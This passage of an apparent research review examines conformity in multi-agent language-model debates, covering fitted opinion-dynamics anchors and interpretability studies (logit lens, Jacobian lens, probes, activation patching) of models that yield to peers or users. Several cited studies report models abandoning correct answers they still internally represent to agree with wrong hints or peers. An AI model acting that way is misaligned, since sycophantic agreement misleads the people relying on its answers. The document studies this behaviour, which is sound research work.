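A single run gives only five changes per agent, so the estimates are very uncertain. Pokharel and Dantu resampled each run's data to find a 95% interval for each agent's anchor pull. The interval included zero for 46% of Llama agents, 73% of Qwen agents and 87% of gpt-oss agents, so for these agents we can't rule out that there was no anchor. They also tried to find out whether anchors move during a debate, which would have helped to separate withholding from internalization, but half a debate contained too few changes to tell.

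The probabilities are a weak point because the models wrote them in their replies, and such numbers can differ from the probabilities a model computes when it chooses its words. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the study that re-asked agents without peers, the stated confidence in 24,500 first answers to MMLU-Pro questions averaged 99% for right answers and 97% for wrong ones. Confidence calculated from output probabilities averaged 92% and 87%. In *CRAwDAD (2025)*, a study of debates between two reasoning models, neither model stated a confidence below 60%, and both seemed to avoid numbers between 65% and 80%. If a model skips part of the scale, a small shift in its leaning can appear in the transcript as a large jump.

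Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from outputs and did not match it to anything inside the model. They say that calling it the model's internal belief is "an interpretation, not a verified claim".

The anchor also doesn't look like the model's disposition. If it were the middle value of that disposition, all three first answers in a debate should fall on the same side of it only about a quarter of the time. Yet in 92% of Llama runs, the fitted anchors for the correct disease lay more than 0.10 outside the range of the first answers. Noise in the division by β will have put some of them there. The rest describe where Llama's answers move when it has to revise them several times, rather than what it tends to say first. The anchor isn't a guide to the truth either, since Llama's groups ended on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two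 models.

### Other sources of the same pull

Repeated reconsideration might produce the pull without any debate. Every prompt after the first asked for updated predictions, and Pokharel and Dantu had no control in which an agent revised its answer five times without a neighbour. If Llama's probability for COVID also rose from 0.60 to 0.93 in such a control, the rise would still be evidence about Llama, but it would not show that an agent had resisted its neighbours' influence.

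*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) included a control of this kind for eight models with up to nine billion parameters. The prompt showed the model a percentage, presented as its own earlier confidence in a claim, followed by a peer's percentage. Dhayalkar calculated the model's updated percentage from the probabilities it gave to each digit. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside the range between the two percentages shown. Many of these moved in the direction the model drifted without a peer. For Llama-3.1-8B, 41% of updates left the range, but only 4% left it against that drift. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 38% and 13%.

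When an agent's number was far from its peer's, between 5% and 24% of updates moved it further away. Dhayalkar interprets this as repulsion. An anchor on the opposite side of the agent from its peer can have the same effect. In the worked example, such an anchor moves the agent from 0.60 to 0.70 although its neighbour is at 0.50.

Stated confidence may also rise just because a debate goes on. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win (2025)* asked debaters how likely they were to win. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and the prompt said its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its average estimate rose from 50% to 55.8% and then to 57.1%. A strong pull toward an anchor at about 57.5% would reproduce both increases, but it is implausible that the model believed 57.5% all along.

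Agreement can have a similar effect. If two people hold independent pieces of evidence, each strong enough to raise an even chance to 60%, the two pieces together raise it to 69%. This is almost exactly the step in the worked example, but no anchor is involved. Copies of one model that read the same symptoms have no independent evidence, but they may still treat a matching answer as confirmation. In *CRAwDAD*, confidence rose sharply once the two models agreed.

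The shared prompt is another possible explanation. All three agents read the same symptoms and the same list of diseases in every round, so any wording that favours one disease pulls them all the same way, and this appears in the fit as three similar anchors. The prompt for the first answer also included a sample reply that gave the top disease a probability of 0.40, while the later prompts had no sample. If a model stayed near the sample's numbers at first and then used its own scale, its probability could rise above the starting range without the model leaning any further towards the disease. A researcher could test this by changing the sample and running the debate again.

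### Fits to other discussions

Other teams have found behaviour much closer to the classical models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Each agent began with an assigned stance from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a program scored the sentiment of its messages. They concluded that four of the five language models they tried, all except Mistral Large, were largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so an agent's first opinion had a weight of only 2% to 18% in each update.

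This result is easier to reconcile with hidden anchors than it seems. Noah is an invented person, chosen so that the models would have no prior knowledge of him, and a model with no leaning on a topic has no anchor to pull it outside the range of starting opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen condition, He and colleagues also kept each agent's first opinion in its prompt, which could create the pull that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes. They tested the fit only on the discussions used to make it. When five different models debated each other, the estimated influence changed greatly between the two conditions. DeepSeek V3's estimated weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 under DeGroot and zero under Friedkin–Johnsen, so one discussion is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

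On real topics, a group's starting opinions often don't predict where it ends up. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran 80-round discussions among 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on topics such as euthanasia and remote work. DeGroot's model predicted quite well how fast the agents' opinions would converge, but it correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against in only 32% of cases, about the same as guessing. Agents drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even in groups that had started with a large majority on the other side.

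Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much such a drift matters. They fitted eight combinations of possible influences to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, then tested them on new runs. Adding a pull towards one position shared by all the agents reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The pull back to an agent's first opinion never had a weight above 4%. When Llama 3.1 agents discussed gun control, an agent's next opinion depended 67% on its current one, 29% on the shared position, 4% on its first opinion and 0.4% on its neighbours. On several topics, a combination without peer influence predicted opinions as well as any other.

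Probine and colleagues warn against treating the shared position as the model's attitude, because it may also reflect the prompt, the language typical of a topic and their method of scoring messages. The prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance, which could affect every estimate. The shared position also can't be used to tell one agent from another. It provides information about the model and the topic, much like the leaning an observer could measure by running the model alone many times.

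Estimates for individual agents may not carry over from one question to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to debates among five copies of GPT-5.4 Mini or of two Qwen2.5 models. In that model, each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's first opinions. The fit was close, but the weights varied widely between questions. One or a few agents usually had most of the influence, typically those that started out more confident than the rest. An agent that looks stubborn on one question may therefore just have been confident in that answer.

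*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides the closest comparison between a fitted pull and what a model says alone. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements, such as "Pizza is better than sushi". After each exchange, the researchers asked both agents for their opinion in a separate request that did not stay in the conversation. They also used a negated version of every statement. A model that prefers pizza should reverse its answer when the statement is negated, while a model that tends to agree will agree with both versions. The researchers could therefore estimate the pull of the topic separately from a habit of agreeing. That habit was strong in Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero in GPT-4o mini.

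The agents moved towards positions that broadly matched the opinions the same models gave when asked without an assigned stance. Brockers and colleagues then trained versions of the Mixtral model on Telegram messages that ranged from denial of climate change to strong concern, and the fitted positions shifted in the same order, from denial to concern. The method also recovered the correct values from artificial data in which they had set the pulls. These checks make it more likely that such a fit can detect a model's real leaning, at least when an experimenter has assigned the opening opinions.

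They also found that most of the pulls faded within a few exchanges, whereas Pokharel and Dantu assume an anchor that pulls equally hard in every round. Opinions moved least in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the most capable models in the study. In these two models, the partner's influence was about as large as the pull of the topic or larger. On some topics that pull was so weak that it was hard to tell from the data which position it led to.

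## Reading internal activity after a model yields

Almost all the evidence so far, including the anchors Pokharel and Dantu fitted to debates, comes from what agents write. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine the numbers the network computes just before an agent repeats its peers' answer.

Suppose an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is and says Madrid. Three peers then say Rome, and the agent switches. Nobody has mentioned Spain, but the agent's network may still carry information about Spain when it says Rome. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such traces in four models and often found them. But a trace of Spain is weaker evidence about the agent's view than it may seem.

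### Turning activations into words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A few dozen layers in turn read the list and add to it. Layers can also bring in information from earlier tokens through attention, which is how a peer's message can affect the agent's next word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to score every token it could write next.

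The logit lens applies this final step early. If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, the lens computes

softmax(W norm(hₗ)),

where norm rescales the numbers as the model does before its output, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would favour if it had to stop at layer l.

A middle layer may store information in a form that the last layer doesn't use, and the logit lens can then miss it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable partly for this reason. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects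 the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final/∂hₗ.

The Jacobian lens then computes

softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ)).

In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the output score for "Spain" is the first number. A middle layer stores Spain as (0, 3), and later layers swap the two positions. If we leave out the rescaling, the logit lens reads the first number and gives Spain a score of 0. The Jacobian lens applies the matrix Jₗ, which includes the later swap, so it turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and gives Spain a score of 3.

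Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the replacement produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. The lens can therefore find intermediate steps that a model uses but does not write out.

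This method mostly works with single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to express. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, adds that in the last layers the readings become more like the model's output.

### Looking for the abandoned answer

Most studies of a model's internal activity after it yields look for the answer that the model gave up. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. The sentence always named a wrong option, and seven small models agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

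In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the first ten layers. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the correct answer pulled ahead from about layer 16. With the opinion, the user's answer took the lead by about layer 19, and the correct answer never had a strong lead. So despite the paper's title, the logit lens mostly shows a preference for the correct answer failing to form, rather than forming and then being overridden.

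Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the stronger claim that Gemma-2-9B erased its knowledge of the correct answer when it followed a wrong hint. They gave it and two other small models medical questions with a hint that a physician favoured a wrong option. They had trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations recorded without the hint. When Gemma followed the hint, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

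The same figures could also arise if the probe learned to detect the letter the model is about to write, since without a hint that letter is usually correct. When the model follows the hint, such a probe would return the physician's letter and score close to zero, whatever else the network still encodes. One of their examples supports this explanation. Gemma still reasoned correctly that a patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

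*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a debate. Three simulated peers argued for a wrong answer to questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly with high confidence, and the model switched its answer on 76% of the questions. To find where in the model this happened, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question with and without the peers, then copied the residual stream from the run without peers into the run with them, one layer at a time.

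Copying it at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because the peers' messages could still affect later layers. Copying it at layer 18 or above restored 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. The messages had therefore taken effect by layer 18, mostly from layer 14 onwards. When a peer argued for the correct answer, activity in these layers stayed close to that in the run without peers, and the rate of switching fell to 5%.

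This places the change slightly earlier than Wang and colleagues did in the same model, though the kind of pressure and the method both differed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a user's opinion reaches the last token in earlier layers than the answer does, in a form the logit lens cannot show.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also took the 100 patterns of activity that peers had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The wrong answer's probability fell by 22 percentage points, but the correct answer's rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other wrong options. If the peers' influence had only masked an intact correct answer, that answer should have gained more.

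Other evidence suggests that some disagreement survives. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in twelve open-weight models. Many of the heads that responded most to a false statement on its own also responded most when a user stated a false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model resist a user, which suggests that a signal of error is still present under pressure. That signal doesn't show which answer the model would have given instead.

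### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou also began with the answer letter, and first tested their method in a setting where they knew what it should find. A coordinator told the agent to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. The method should have found the agent's own letter in the activations, but it ranked that letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

Among agents that had given in to peers, the method ranked the original letter first about 6% of the time. Because the control failed, this low rate does not show that peers had actually persuaded nearly all of them.

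They therefore used two-step questions and looked for a premise of the answer. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located", a model has to go from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The middle step here is Spain, and in most questions the middle step is never mentioned in the conversation. Other questions went from a person to a birth city to a country, or from a university to its city to a country.

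Ni and Zou kept only questions for which the model could complete both steps and the whole statement. These made up 3% to 9% of the collection, depending on the model. Each agent first answered alone, and only agents that answered correctly continued. Three scripted peers then repeated the same wrong answer, which came from another true fact. If they said Rome, for example, the middle step behind their answer was Italy. A moderator asked the agent to complete the statement again, and the researchers read the residual stream at the point where the agent's new answer began.

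For each model, the researchers used one set of facts to choose the layers, question types and hypotheses, and registered these choices before running the test on facts with different middle steps. This made it harder to pick layers that happened to give the desired result, although the rule for choosing layers changed between models.

### What the scores mean

The Jacobian lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, which has 128,000 to 262,000 entries in these models. A reading counts as a hit if the middle step is among the top 100 tokens. The researchers also measured the hit rate for a control, such as a country that appears nowhere in the conversation, and subtracted it from the hit rate for the middle step. If Spain is a hit in 90% of readings and the control country in 5%, the score is 0.85. The score averages over layers as well as agents, so it is not the share of agents that kept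 their view.

The table shows results for agents that gave in. In the "hidden" runs, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer in the prompt with "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score, visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
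| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, the trace was strong in one model, modest in two and nearly absent in Llama. Giving in weakened the trace in all four models. For the models in table order, the scores of agents that gave in were 89%, 52%, 28% and 6% of their scores on the same questions when their peers agreed with them.

The logit lens scored 0.00 to 0.06 on the same agents. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had chosen layers where the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens in the development data, so this comparison favours the Jacobian lens. Gemma gives a fairer test, because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted no difference between the two. The Jacobian lens still scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05.

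The scores depend heavily on the cut-off of 100. With a cut-off of 10, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. Without any cut-off, the Jacobian lens ranks the original middle step above the control in every model, including Llama, but the logit lens then does about as well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. The evidence that a trace exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that only the Jacobian lens can find it.

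Agents that gave in also showed the middle step behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the Qwen models and Gemma. Agents that only heard a peer mention the wrong answer, and kept their own, scored no more than 0.03. So on average, agents that gave in showed the middle steps behind both their own original answer and their peers' answer. Ni and Zou did not check whether both steps were present in the same agent at once.

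### Memory or fresh calculation

When the agent's first answer was visible, the prompt still contained the word Madrid, and the network could have worked back from Madrid to Spain. That can't be the only source of the trace, because all four models also showed it when the first answer was hidden.

In another version, the agents heard from the peers before giving any answer. Those that gave the peers' answer still scored between 0.21 and 0.50. These agents had no first answer to remember, so the network must have computed the middle step from the question.

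Every agent in the main test started with the correct answer, so its first answer always matched what the model could work out. An agent that had first said Lisbon by mistake might show the same trace of Spain. The trace may therefore reflect the model's disposition more than one agent's first answer.

Hiding the first answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 89% of questions when the answer was hidden, up from 8%, and the two other models with visible traces also yielded more often. Llama yielded less often, falling from 90% to 71%. Qian's opinion debates showed a similar anchoring effect in the probabilities of the options. Removing earlier answers from the prompt may therefore make some agents much more likely to adopt their peers' answer, while the final transcript shows the same unanimity.

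### Putting the middle step back

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Ni and Zou tried to test whether it does by strengthening the trace. The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, and moving the stream that way makes the model more likely to write that token. In agents that had given in, they added, just before the answer, the direction for the original middle step. They then checked whether the most likely next token was the start of the original answer.

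At the best strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the direction for an unrelated control restored it in 8% and 9%. In Gemma, the middle step worked in at most 4% of cases, no better than the control, and in Llama it never worked. The researchers had not registered this test in advance and picked the best strength afterwards. For the larger Qwen model, the margins of error around the 19% and 9% results meet.

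The method worked in every model, because adding the direction for the original answer restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases. In Qwen, then, the agent could still use Spain to reach Madrid after it had said Rome. But the test strengthened the trace of Spain, so it doesn't show that the trace was already pushing the agent towards Madrid. Gemma's failure is also inconclusive, since adding a direction once at a single layer may not match how that model uses the middle step.

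### When the trace is missing

Llama's score of 0.03 is weak evidence that its agents had changed their minds. In a check on the development data, Ni and Zou had a coordinator tell agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, and nearly all complied. The instruction gave agents no reason to change their beliefs about the Sagrada Família, yet the score fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other models.

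An agent that has been told what to say doesn't need to work out the answer, so the middle step may never appear in its internal activity. An agent that copies its peers could also skip the calculation. An observer therefore can't tell from a missing trace whether the agent was persuaded, obeyed an instruction or took a shortcut.

Even a strong trace doesn't show what the agent would say in private. Ni and Zou did not ask agents that gave in to answer outside the discussion, so we can't tell from their study whether those with the strongest traces would have gone back to answering "Madrid". The study therefore can't distinguish withholding from internalization.

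### Hidden votes and token probabilities

If agents' activations often encode a better answer than the one they state, a vote based on those activations might be more accurate than a vote on their stated answers. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates among three copies of each model, with real agents in place of the scripted peers. They counted each agent's vote as the candidate answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest.

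After the first exchange, the stated votes were right on 71% to 81% of questions and the votes read from activations on 69% to 79%, with the stated votes ahead in every model. The stated votes stayed ahead in later rounds in three of the four models. In Qwen3.6-27B, their accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the accuracy of votes read from activations stayed at 66% to 69%. The researchers could not explain the drop, but conformity doesn't account for it, since most of the agents that had been right switched to answers no peer had given.

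Agents with correct first answers rarely gave in during these debates, and only Llama had enough cases to analyse. The 29 Llama agents that gave in scored 0.20, about the same as agents that had held out against a wrong peer. This was higher than the 0.03 under scripted peers, although the prompts differed.

Reading a model's activations doesn't always reveal much more than reading its text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the points in a model's written reasoning where it sided with a user's wrong answer. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, probes beat text-only methods by about 15 points. On Falcon-H1R, text-only methods did better by about 9 points.

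Token probabilities are a simpler signal because they need only the model's output. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, recorded them in debates between two agents, a Constructor and an Auditor, while another model judged the quality of each agent's reasoning. They tested whether low confidence identified replies with a critical failure on tasks where the agents scored work against a rubric. Given one reply with such a failure and one without, confidence would be lower for the failed reply about 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing.

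Low probabilities can point to weak reasoning, but their reliability as a sign depends on the agent's role. The probabilities also don't show whether the agent has abandoned an earlier answer. An agent that copies a peer may give the next word a very high probability because the peer has just written it.

### Would such a trace count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They chose the requirements so that a representation that meets them would both play the role of a belief in the model and help people predict its behavior.

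Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise, they couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy can mislead, because a probe may pick up something that only correlates with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

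The trace of Spain is fairly accurate, partly because Ni and Zou used only facts the model had learned and only types of question for which the lens could already detect the middle step in agents without opposing peers.

Coherence requires the representation to be consistent across different wordings of a claim and across logical combinations of claims. For example, a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its denial as false. Coherence is also too weak on its own, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent across sentences as a representation of "this is true".

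Coherence is hard even to apply to the word "Spain". The belief would have to be that the Sagrada Família is in Spain, but the lens shows only that something connected with Spain is active. If such activity were enough for a belief, the trace of Italy would count as one too, and an agent with both would believe that the church was in two countries.

Uniformity requires a model to use the same representation, decoded the same way, across different subjects. The middle steps in *Silent Dissent* were all countries, cities or universities. Nothing comparable exists yet for the opinion questions in many debates. An agent's choice of a clinic over a library, for example, may not depend on any single unstated fact.

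A model uses a representation if it helps determine what the model writes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show why decoding a representation is not enough to establish that the model uses it. They gave twelve models candidate answers from tools and other outside sources. On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected a candidate when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In Llama, they could decode the model's verdict on a candidate from its activations, but pushing the activations along the direction used for decoding barely changed the decision. The same kind of push did change decisions in Gemma.

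By this standard, the injection test gives some evidence that Qwen uses the traces, but none that the other two models do. A more direct test would remove the trace from agents that resist their peers and check whether they then give in. Pandey did something similar by switching off the heads that respond to false claims, which made Gemma-2-2B agree with users far more often. That is better evidence of use, but it concerns a general error signal under pressure from a user. Ni and Zou have no equivalent result for the middle step in a debate.
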